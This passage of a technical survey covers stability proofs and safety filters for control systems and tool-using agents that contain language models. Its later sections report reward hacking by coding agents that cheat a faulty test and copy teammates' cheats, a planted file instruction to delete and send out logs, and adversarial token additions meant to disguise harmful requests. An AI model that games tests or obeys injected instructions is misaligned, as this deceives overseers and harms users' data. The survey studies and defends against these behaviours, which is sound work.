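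The solution is to measure harm in a random sample of the filter's own output. As with the sampled conversations discussed earlier, the result holds only for prompts like those in the sample, not for prompts from users who search for the classifier's mistakes. The 0.86% that Tran and colleagues report is this kind of result. They used another classifier to detect harm, and their paper also cites it as a source of training labels, so the barriers may miss some of the harms that classifier misses.

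If software can read the unsafe condition directly, as with an overdrawn bank account, the filter doesn't need a classifier at all.

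## Can a system be proved stable with a language model inside it?

One can also leave the model unbounded, treat it as an unreliable part of a larger system, and prove that the system stays stable if the model's mistakes are small enough. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, by Haiping Du and Linping Chan, covers this approach for robots, vehicles, power systems and networks.

### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

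Du and Chan favor an arrangement in which a conventional controller with its own stability proof operates the machine, running many times a second. The language model only sets that controller's parameters, such as a target, a limit or an operating mode. It does this every few seconds or minutes, and the software keeps the parameters fixed until the next call. In LanguageMPC, for example, a language model adjusts the settings of a driving controller. The guarantee weakens as the model gets closer to controlling the machine directly. RT-2, which issues robot actions itself, has essentially no formal guarantee.

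Take a greenhouse whose controller measures the temperature x every minute and closes a fifth of the gap to a target θ, which the model sets:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.2 [θ − x(t)].

Control engineers already have tools for loops that run over unreliable networks, and three of the model's weaknesses correspond to familiar network faults.

| Weakness of the model | Network fault | Effect in the greenhouse |
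|---|---|---|
| It takes a minute to answer | Delay | The target rests on old readings |
| A call fails or times out | Lost packet | The previous target stays in force |
| It answers in tokens | Quantization (rounding to a fixed set of values) | Whole degrees only, so an error of up to 0.5 |

These effects are bounded. Suppose the ideal target moves by at most 0.1 degrees a minute and the software calls the model every ten minutes. The current target is then based on readings at most 11 minutes old, so their age adds at most 1.1 degrees of error, or 2.1 degrees after one failed call.

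Hallucination, meaning confident but wrong output, is harder to handle because a wrong target looks just like a right one. Du and Chan write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, the ideal value plus an error, and assume that the error is bounded in probability:

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε).

For each size ε, β(ε) is a limit on the chance that the error is larger than ε.

### From a wrong parameter to a bound

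The next step assumes that the controller is Lipschitz in its parameters, so that an error of δ changes its input to the machine by at most L|δ|. In the greenhouse, L is 0.2. If the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable, the changed input acts as a disturbance, and the usual bound applies. With a constant ideal target and e = x − θ*, the greenhouse follows

e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + 0.2 δ(t).

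If |δ| never exceeds D, the ultimate bound is 0.2D/(1 − 0.8) = D, so the temperature ends up no further from the ideal than the model's worst target. If the model keeps setting the target to 45 degrees, the loop is still stable and the temperature settles at 45 degrees.

Du and Chan call this argument a "design template, not a theorem" because each application has to supply its own assumptions. They found almost no published stability analyses of loops that contain a language model. They model hallucination as a bounded disturbance in one part of the survey, but in another they list it as "unbounded error" and say that finding a bound is the field's most important open problem.

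### Errors without a size

Du and Chan allow the model to set parameters including controller gains and mode numbers, and the Lipschitz step can fail for both.

Suppose the model sets the gain g in the unstable system from the first section, so that u = −g e and e(t+1) = (1.02 − g) e(t) + w(t). The ideal gain of 0.22 gives the factor 0.8. An error of δ in the gain changes the input by δe, so the effect grows with e and no single L works for every state. If the model sets the gain 0.2 too low, the factor reaches 1, and the loop is no longer stable and has no ultimate bound.

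The distance between two mode numbers has no meaning. If a drone's modes are 1 for hovering, 2 for landing and 3 for returning home, choosing 3 instead of 1 is an error of 2. Swapping the numbers for landing and returning home would make the same mistake an error of 1, although the drone would still return home. Choosing a wrong tool or a wrong goal has the same problem. If we assign every wrong choice a size of 1, L becomes the largest effect that any wrong choice can have, and the resulting bound is the same as if we assumed that the model always makes the worst choice.

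### Rare errors over many calls

Even for a number such as a temperature, a bound in probability is much weaker than a bound that always holds. Every random error satisfies the condition for some β, so the condition excludes no errors until someone has measured β. Du and Chan allow β to fall slowly as errors get larger. If β(ε) is 1/ε, for example, the average error may be infinite. They also point out that a model's real error rate can't be determined from its confidence.

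Ordinary input-to-state stability depends on the largest disturbance so far, which tends to grow with the number of calls to the language model. If each call has an independent chance p of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per call | 100 calls | 1,000 calls | 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
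| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A supervisor that the software calls every ten seconds reaches 1,000 calls in less than three hours.

A serious error need not be a disaster if the system recovers. In e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + w(t), the error from a single disturbance of 100 shrinks to about 11 after ten steps. If |w| is at most 1 on ordinary calls and at most 100 on one call in a thousand, its average is at most 1.1, so the average size of e is eventually at most 5.5. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory for random disturbances that have no upper limit and applies it to a two-legged robot facing steps of random height. Applying the theory to a language model would first require knowing how the model's errors are distributed. A bound on the average error is also of little use when a single error is irreversible, such as deleting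 a database that has no backup.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several results that are consistent with errors becoming more likely after a first one. In one set of 2,518 runs, the agents seldom detected their errors and often didn't recover after the first. If the average error rate stays at 0.1% but errors come ten in a row, the chance of meeting any in 1,000 calls drops from 63% to about 10%. However, ten consecutive disturbances of 100 raise e to about 450.

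Assuming that errors are independent still gives a useful baseline. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model finish much longer tasks. But it also reports that accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long task and that models may correct their mistakes.

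Real models can do worse than a baseline that assumes independent errors. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a test of ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. The baseline predicts 33.0% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors. Persistence can't fully explain them, because the baseline already counts a run as lost at its first failure. Long tasks also seem to be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones.

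### When the premise is sound

The bound on δ holds if ordinary software limits the parameter before it reaches the controller. Suppose the software clips every target to between 18 and 24 degrees. Each new temperature is a weighted average of the old temperature and the target, so once the greenhouse is in that range it stays there, whatever the model writes, even in response to a malicious prompt. The proof doesn't require knowing β or counting the calls.

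This works because the target is a number in known units and every value in the range is safe, in any sequence. The proof would hold even if the targets were chosen at random, so tests are needed to show whether the model picks good ones. Clipping also prevents the model from setting the target to 28 degrees on the rare night when that would be right. For choices that aren't numbers, such as which tool to use, the closest equivalent is a list of permitted actions.

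### When the agent may change its own controller

A language model that switches rapidly between controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller would stabilize it alone. This can happen because a controller may briefly increase an error before reducing it.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies what happens when an agent makes such changes itself. It defines agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while the system runs, and distinguishes five cumulative levels.

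| Level | What the agent may change | What this adds to the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed rule |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | Rules that vary over time |
| 3 | Which controller or tool to use, from a fixed set | Switching |
| 4 | How the components connect, for example by inserting a planner | Changes of structure |
| 5 | Its goals and the design itself | A moving objective |

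Above level 1, the machine's own state no longer determines what happens next. Eslami and Yu therefore use an augmented state,

ξ = (x, θ, σ, c, ζ, m),

where x is the state of the machine, θ the controller's parameters, σ the active controller, c the arrangement of components, ζ a description of the goal, and m the agent's memory.

To limit switching, they give each controller its own Lyapunov function V, which shrinks at a rate γ while that controller is active. At a switch, a different V takes over, and its value may be up to ν times larger. If switches are τ seconds apart, V is multiplied by at most ν e^(−γτ) from one switch to the next. This is below 1 if τ is greater than ln(ν)/γ. Adapting the parameters at a speed ρ slows the decay, and so does a total delay of T seconds. Stability then requires

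γ > aρ + bT + ln(ν)/τ,

where a and b measure how sensitive V is to adaptation and delay. Changes of structure and of goals add similar terms. Eslami and Yu describe this as a budget that all of the agent's freedoms share, so an agent that adapts faster or waits longer for its tools has to switch less often.

They tested the condition on a simulated machine with two state variables, for which they estimated γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, a = 0.8 and b = 2.5.

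| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 (ρ = 0.15) | 2.800 (ρ = 3.5) |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 (0.03 s) | 0.500 (0.20 s) |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 (every 4 s) | 1.971 (every 0.4 s) |
| Remaining margin | +0.217 | −4.662 |
| Result | Settles | Diverges |

The simulation supports the limits on switching and delay. It can't support the limit on adaptation, because the adapting parameter doesn't appear in the machine's equation as printed. Adaptation, the largest term in the unstable case, therefore had no effect on the outcome. The other two terms exceed the budget even without it.

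The simulation did not include a language model, and one would probably have been too slow for this machine. The guarantee's delay limit is 0.24 seconds, but a model that reasons and calls tools often needs many seconds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system may still be stable with a longer delay, but the guarantee no longer applies. A machine that does everything a thousand times more slowly could tolerate a delay of four minutes, so the approach suits a greenhouse better than a drone.

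The theorem that combines all the mechanisms has a gap. It requires V to be positive whenever the parameters or the goal variables differ from zero, but also to shrink toward zero while those variables are held fixed. Both conditions can hold only if the variables are zero. The earlier theorem, on adaptation and switching alone, avoids this conflict because its V depends only on the machine's state. Defining V the same way in the combined theorem would probably repair it. Even then, every mode and every goal would need the same resting point. If an agent decides to send a drone to a different place, the resting point moves and the theorem doesn't apply.

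Eslami and Yu include a term for ambiguity in language, but set it to zero and leave it for future work. They also acknowledge that constants such as a may be hard to verify when a language model makes the decisions.

Their most practical result can be applied without knowing how the model decides. Suppose the software switches to one controller when a score rises above h and to the other when it falls below −h. If the score can't change by more than M per second, consecutive switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. With M = 1 and h = 1, that is two seconds, more than the 1.3 seconds the simulated machine needs between switches without adaptation or delay. A timer that rejects early switches would also guarantee a minimum gap.

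### Does stability belong to the surrounding software?

Both the clipped target and the timer are outside the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that an agent's reliability in general also comes from outside the model. The harness is the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools, checks its outputs and determines when to retry or stop. They treat the harness as the controller and the model as an open-loop policy whose only input is the context the harness gives it. They call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases.

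Whoever applies this definition chooses how to measure the distance. An agent that does nothing counts as stable because its distance stays constant, while a programmer who takes a working program apart to rebuild it counts as unstable for a while. Requiring the distance to fall eventually would fit both cases better.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by running three models with three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks. The simplest harness had no retries or checks, while the fullest one checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

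| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. This is good evidence that retries and checks help, but the ratio depends on which models are compared, and Zhang and colleagues picked theirs because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. The grid also measures success, not stability. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring recovery as the chance that an agent gets back on track within k steps of an error, but they didn't measure it in this experiment.

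### Several agents at once

With several agents, the output of one can disturb another. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, analyzes a group of models that keep learning and influence one another's updates. For two agents, without noise or a shared target, the equations are

dW₁/dt = −αW₁ − cW₂ and dW₂/dt = −αW₂ − cW₁.

W summarizes how far each model's weights have moved from a reference point, α is the rate at which each returns to that point on its own, and c is the strength of the coupling. Adding the equations shows that the sum of the two W values decays at the rate α + c, and subtracting them shows that the difference decays at the rate α − c. If c is larger than α, the difference grows and the pair is unstable, even though each agent would be stable alone.

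For larger groups, the threshold is α/|λ|, where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix that records who influences whom. With five agents and α = 0.10, the group tolerates a coupling of 0.40 if everyone influences everyone, 0.124 if the agents form a ring, and 0.10 if all the influence runs through one central agent.

Nagaraj also simulated ten agents with the same small hidden drift. None triggered its individual alarm, but the sum over all ten triggered the joint alarm. The drift raised both the individual and joint values to about 1.66 times normal, which is below the individual threshold of 2 times normal but above the joint threshold of 1.5. The lower joint threshold is justified because random fluctuations partly cancel in a sum, but the result concerns drift detection and doesn't involve any coupling.

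Nagaraj calls the linear model a "tractable idealization", and the simulations use the model's equations instead of trained networks. The agents in the model become unstable by moving apart, and moving together is their most stable pattern, so the model can't describe agents that copy one another's mistakes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents copied their teammates' cheating. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, and they could report the problem instead. Only 7% of the agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after they saw a teammate's cheat that the system had labeled as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record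 cheated too.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the early cheats must have had a cause other than contagion from the planted agent, because 11% of a network with 191 live agents is about 21 agents, and only six neighbors could have seen the planted cheat. In a separate experiment, agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

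Stability here depends on whether each cheat leads to fewer than one new cheat on average. Vaid measured how often agents cheated after seeing one unlabeled cheat among the work of six teammates. Multiplying that rate by six gives a rough estimate of how many new cheats each cheat causes at the start.

| Warnings from honest agents | Agents who cheated | Rough growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 80 | 4.6 |
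| One | 12 of 80 | 0.9 |
| Two | 2 of 80 | 0.15 |

The factor doesn't account for overlapping neighborhoods or agents that already cheat, and the actual outbreak grew only about 1.4-fold per round. Warnings slowed the outbreak in the networks, where 12% of the agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. But a warning works much less well once the system has accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 82% of the agents cheated despite the warning after such a cheat was accepted.

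Most of these experiments began with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may differ on other tasks. The results also suggest that reliability depends on the model as well as the harness. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5, shown an accepted cheat under the same rules, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

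## Can an agent's actions be bounded when its text cannot?

Clipping the target keeps the greenhouse safe whatever the model writes, because the permitted targets are safe in any order. With purchases, steering or changes to a computer network, actions that are harmless individually can still lead to a state with no safe continuation. A filter on these actions therefore has to check that each one leaves a safe way to continue.

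### The margin to failure

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) developed such a filter in *From Refusal to Recovery*. In their framework, the world has a true state s, such as a car's position and heading or the contents of a shopping cart. The agent can't see s, but it receives text describing it, for example that the first obstacle is 26 meters away. The agent condenses the texts and actions so far into an internal representation z. The surrounding software turns the agent's reply into an action, which changes s.

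Failure is defined as a set of world states, without reference to the agent's words, and the margin ℓ(s) is the distance to that set. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart's total. An account balance passes two of the four tests from the first section, since software can read it and people care about it.

A positive margin doesn't ensure safety. A car two meters from a wall at ten meters per second hasn't crashed yet, but it will. The safety value function takes the future into account:

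V(z) = max over all ways of acting of [the smallest margin from now on].

If V is zero or more, some way of acting avoids failure. If V is negative, none does. One can compute V a step at a time:

V(z) = max over actions a of Q(z, a), with Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(next state), expected V(next z)}.

An action is therefore worth the margin right after it or the best that is still achievable from there, whichever is lower.

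### A cart that can't be saved

In one test by Pandya and colleagues, a shopping agent has a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. They show a cart with seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B removed five of them in the order below. The last two columns are calculated from the prices. The margin has to count only at checkout here, because the cart starts far over budget.

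| Item removed | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest total still possible | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $469.89 | 5 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | 4 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | 3 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | 2 | $50.99 | −0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | 1 | $118.98 | −68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | 0 | $118.98 | −68.98 |

After the third removal, four items remain and the agent can remove two more. The cheapest two it could keep cost $50.99 together, so it will exceed the $50 budget by at least 99 cents whatever it does next. The total fell at every step, including the third, so tracking it would not have revealed the problem.

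The filter checks Q before each action. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. Here it would have allowed the first two removals and replaced the third, whose Q is −0.99, with the removal of an expensive item, which keeps V at 18.54. Most guardrails for language models only refuse, which wouldn't have helped because the cart would still have been over budget at checkout.

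### The learned approximation

For this cart, a few lines of code that sort the prices can compute V exactly. No such shortcut exists for a car that the agent knows only from a description, so Pandya and colleagues trained a guardrail to estimate Q. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model tries actions in a simulator, which returns the resulting margins, and training adjusts its estimates toward

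Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(next state) + γ min{ℓ(next state), best Q after that}.

When the discount γ is below 1, this update is a contraction, unlike the exact recursion, so repeated updates of an exact table of values would converge to a single answer. The convergence proof doesn't extend to a neural network, which only approximates the table.

The discount also makes the values too high when failure is distant. Suppose the margin stays at 1 for k steps and then drops to −1 permanently, whatever the agent does. The exact value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9, this is positive from k = 7 on, so the filter would allow an action that makes failure unavoidable eight steps later. With γ = 0.99, it is positive from k = 69 on.

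Even the exact recursion gives a guarantee only if each action has one possible result. If an action leads with equal probability to a state with V = 10 or a state with V = −4, the average is 3 and the filter allows it, but failure is then unavoidable half the time. To give a guarantee, the recursion would have to use the worst possible result instead of the average.

The evidence for the trained guardrail, ReGuard, therefore comes from tests rather than a proof. In the driving test, a simulated car moves among obstacles at constant speed, and the guardrail chooses whether it goes left, right or straight ahead. The test compares ReGuard with a guardrail trained the same way but with access to the true state.

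| Guardrail in control of the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgment of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no training | 22.8% | 76.8% |

A small model trained on real outcomes did much better than far larger models without that training, though newer models that reason for longer might narrow the gap. A variant trained on the reference guardrail's choices reached 81.9%, so the text contains most of the information a driver needs.

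ReGuard mostly erred by approving unsafe actions. It approved 99% of the actions after which its recovery policy kept the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those after which recovery failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover.

ReGuard also worked as a filter for three Llama agents, raising the success rate of all three without retraining. It was compared with a monitor modeled on LlamaGuard, a well-known safety classifier, and trained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation at every alarm, and the agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the alarm often came too late to steer away.

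In the shopping test, ReGuard met the budget with seven of eight carts. GPT-4o did equally well without training, and the three Llama models each met it with four or five. ReGuard's final total for the cart above was $40.94, which is within the budget, but an exact filter could have reached $31.46.

### Several worlds behind one text

The theory also assumes that the representation z decodes to one true state of the world. Pandya and colleagues note that z may fit several states, in which case all of them would have to be safe, but they set this case aside to simplify the presentation.

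Suppose a shopping agent sees a balance of $50 but can't tell whether a pending payment of $30 has already been deducted. A $15 purchase is safe in either case, but a $40 purchase is safe only if the payment has been deducted. *AI Harness* (2026) proves that a guarantee requires a single action that is safe in every state compatible with what the filter observes. Such an action may not exist. For example, if a text mentions an obstacle ahead but not which side is open, steering either way could be fatal. The filter then needs more information or a safe way to stop. *SafeCommit* (2026) builds this requirement into an agent, which takes an action only if it is safe in every state the agent has not ruled out. Otherwise, the agent looks for more information, defers or abstains.

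Learned representations make the problem worse because they compress what the agent observes. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which studies such filters for physical systems, points out that distinct physical states can collapse into one representation, and a certificate computed from that representation can then indicate safety while the real system is unsafe. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter calibrated to rarely accept failures will also refuse a safe state that shares a representation with an unsafe one. The learned world model may also be wrong outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes one that predicted a robot would teleport out of danger.

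### A finite list of actions

A designer can avoid learned representations by giving the agent a short list of permitted actions and proving a property of every sequence of those actions. *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to defending company networks. The agent configures endpoint detection and response software, which monitors individual computers for signs of an attack.

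The language model decides on strategy, and conventional programs do the calculations. They compute best responses in the game between attacker and defender, update an estimate from sensor data, and analyze the attack graph, which maps the routes an intruder could take. The model then picks an action from a finite catalog, and the interface enforces the choice.

The certificate is a Lyapunov function, and the proof assistant Lean has checked its proof. This check rules out gaps in the reasoning, but the description of the network could still be wrong. The certificate covers controllability, observability and input-to-state stability, with the attacker's moves treated as the disturbance. Two corollaries extend it to any defender and any attacker that choose from the catalogs.

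On 282 attack graphs from real companies, the certified properties held by a comfortable margin. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the defender, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple greedy program, and that payoff was the same in all 40 runs, across four temperatures. In another 40 runs, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse defenses but never used an action outside the catalog.

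One of the eight authors, Snehal Antani, is chief executive of the security company Horizon3, which presents the work as its own research and sells a product based on it. In its announcement, Horizon3 (2026) reports that the system reached a strong defense in about three rounds on average, that every change of policy improved the defender's position, and that the system "remains stable even when attackers try new tactics". That last claim goes beyond the corollaries, which cover only attackers who choose from a catalog. The company also reports no actions outside the approved list in more than 420 deployments, as one would expect when the interface enforces the list.

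### A certificate for any controller

The two Claude models differed in how well they defended the network under the same certificate. A simpler example helps explain why. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, consider an agent that works with files. They reduce its whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. For each combination of facts, a filter lists the permitted tools, and halting is always permitted.

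Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of irreversible harm within k tool calls, starting from the combination s. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after a halt. Otherwise

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of [the average of V_(k−1) over the possible results of a].

The maximum in this recursion selects the most harmful permitted action, whereas in the cart's recursion it selects the best available one. If the most harmful permitted action has a 1% chance of causing harm, the worst controller repeats it at every call, and over ten calls the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. No controller that obeys the filter can exceed this probability. The bound remains 9.6% even if the model in use would never choose that action.

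Since the probabilities are unknown, Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and assume the worst values the data allow at a chosen confidence level. If an action never occurs in the logs, they assume the worst of its listed possible results, so the logs don't have to contain any accidents.

They built one filter from the logs of a scripted agent and used it on language models without recalculating anything. The model could try again after a blocked call, but four blocked calls in a row ended the task. In about a quarter of the runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete important logs and send them out. The table shows the results at a temperature of 0, with 150 runs per agent.

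| Agent | Unsafe runs, without and with filter | Successful runs, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked this, the model went back for the confirmation and often completed the task. The smallest model began every run with the same forbidden change, and every run ended in a safe halt with the task incomplete.

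All four agents have the same certificate, and so would a program that picked permitted tools at random. Baheri and Wei write that it "belongs to the interface, not the model". This is very useful in practice, because companies replace their models every few months and nobody can yet prove much about any of them. But it also means the certificate contains no information about which actions the model proposes, how often the filter has to stop it, or whether it will succeed. A proof that such a loop is stable therefore doesn't show that the language model itself is stable.

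The proof still relies on premises about the environment, including that the chosen facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what a tool call will do. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether earlier states help predict the next one. When they left out the fact about confirmation, the test detected the omission in four of the seven cases it could check. They stress that such a test can show that a set of facts is incomplete but can never prove that it is complete.

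### Which tasks allow it

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines which rules a filter can enforce if it must decide before each action. An assistant that sends emails and payments might have three rules: a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, no messages after the user revokes access, and no emails containing personal data to unapproved recipients. The filter can enforce the first rule with a running total and the second with a yes-or-no flag. The third requires a person or program to judge whether an email contains personal data, and that judgment can be wrong, as it can with the classifiers in the text filters.

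Ray also proves that such a filter can enforce only rules whose violation becomes definite at some step. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the agent hasn't yet broken the rule when it pays, and the filter can't undo the payment afterwards.

Spending is the easiest case because money has a unit and software can track the total. This works only if every payment passes through the filter. If the agent can also use a browser with a saved credit card, a limit on the payment tool does not bound its total spending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, states more generally that where a filter is enforced determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block. Driving has measurable distances and known physics, but a moving car has no equivalent of the halt action, so the filter needs a working recovery policy.

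A finite list of permitted actions suits configuration tasks if it covers the details of each command. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service run. Setting the number to five may be fine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down, even though the agent uses the same permitted tool both times.

A list of allowed actions doesn't effectively limit open-ended programming, because the single entry "run this program" permits everything the program might do. A sandbox can keep the program away from certain files and networks while it runs there, but this doesn't establish that the program is correct or that it will be harmless once people install it elsewhere.

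Advice affects the world only if its recipient acts on it. In a third test by Pandya and colleagues, another language model played the driver, and ReGuard could only write advice. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering choice. It stepped in when the driver's plan looked dangerous, which raised the share of successful trips from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that followed only advice that seemed urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Training on outcomes had taught ReGuard to persuade this driver by stressing the danger and writing "RIGHT" in capital letters.

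In a driving simulator, a crash quickly shows that the driver took a wrong turn. Software cannot measure a comparable safety margin after each sentence of medical, legal or political advice, and the effects of that advice may appear only years later. When the concern is persuasion, the harm is a change in someone's beliefs, which no tool interface can block. A finite list of approved sentences would bound the text, but it would remove the reason for using a language model.

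### What the restrictions cost

A filter that permits only halting has a certified risk of zero, and Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". Ray measures a filter's downside as the probability that it alters an action that complied with the rules. This measure does not count useful actions that the rules forbid. A catalog may lack the one setting that would stop a new kind of attack.

Limited data makes Baheri and Wei's filter more restrictive. In a test on a small grid, the filter forbade 50.5% of the available moves. It would have forbidden only 25.5% if the statistical method could have used all the logged data. The certified risk was 7.2%, while the true risk under the worst permitted behavior was 0.9%.

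However, the number of forbidden actions is a poor measure of lost usefulness. In the file task, a crude rule that banned every rarely seen action forbade 80.2% of the options, compared with 4.2% for the certified filter. A competent agent succeeded 99% of the time under both, because it didn't need the forbidden actions.

The drawbacks of a restriction also depend on where it applies. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways to stop an agent from changing records before a required verification. One limits the agent to certain tools in each phase, and the other checks only the calls that would change a record.

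| Restriction | Unauthorized changes, share of write calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Tools limited by phase | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Check before each change | 0 of 467 | 49.0% |

The phase limits reduced the number of completed tasks by more than half and didn't prevent any unauthorized changes. The check before each change prevented all unauthorized changes without measurably reducing task success.

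## Do the guarantees survive an adversary?

In the file task, hidden instructions could not make an agent bypass the filter on its tool calls. Many of the other guarantees in this report assume that nobody is aiming the disturbance at the system.

### Chance, the worst case and an opponent

If a coin flip sets w to +1 or −1 at each step of the earlier error system, e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + w(t), the error mostly stays within a few units of zero. Starting from zero, it rises above 4.9 within 18 steps only if all 18 flips give +1, a 1 in 262,144 chance. An adversary who chooses the signs can guarantee this by choosing +1 every time.

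The ultimate bound of 5 holds in both cases because its proof assumes the worst possible sequence. Robust control means designing for the worst disturbance within a known bound. Knowing how the controller works doesn't help an attacker break this guarantee, as long as they can't make |w| larger than 1.

An attacker who knows the defense will therefore look for ways around its assumptions, such as a larger w, an input that the equations leave out, or a weakness in the sensor. Gusts of wind don't do this, and records of past gusts are good evidence about future ones. Attackers change their methods once a defense is in place, so records of past attacks are weaker evidence.

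### Small edits with large effects

Applying robust control to text requires a measure of size under which small inputs have small effects. The number of changed words isn't such a measure, because limiting it doesn't limit the effect of an edit. If an assistant that runs a pet feeder reads "The cat has not eaten" instead of "The cat has eaten", the one added word reverses the correct action, while three added pages of recipes wouldn't affect it.

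Requiring that a one-word edit never change the assistant's decision would not help either. A series of one-word edits can turn any message into any other, so the assistant would have to make the same decision for every message. A useful system can therefore be robust to small edits only around some of its inputs.

The attacker also uses the same channel as the user. A limit of 50 words per message restricts both, and a web page that an agent reads arrives as tokens, just like the user's request. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note that attacks on image classifiers have to be too small for people to notice, but a user who wants a harmful answer has no reason to hide the attack. The adversarial text can be longer than the request.

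### Certificates by deletion

Kumar and colleagues nevertheless obtained a guarantee by restricting it to harmful requests. Their method, erase-and-check, assumes that an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to d tokens. For each set of tokens the attacker could have added, the software deletes that set and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter flags any of these versions, the software rejects the message. One version is the original request, so if the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the software rejects the message whichever permitted tokens the attacker added.

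The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the tokens. It also shows that the certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which is easy to measure. This rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, though the second figure comes from only 120 requests.

The number of shortened versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a message of 50 tokens and at most six additions, the counts are as follows.

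| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 285 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 18 million |

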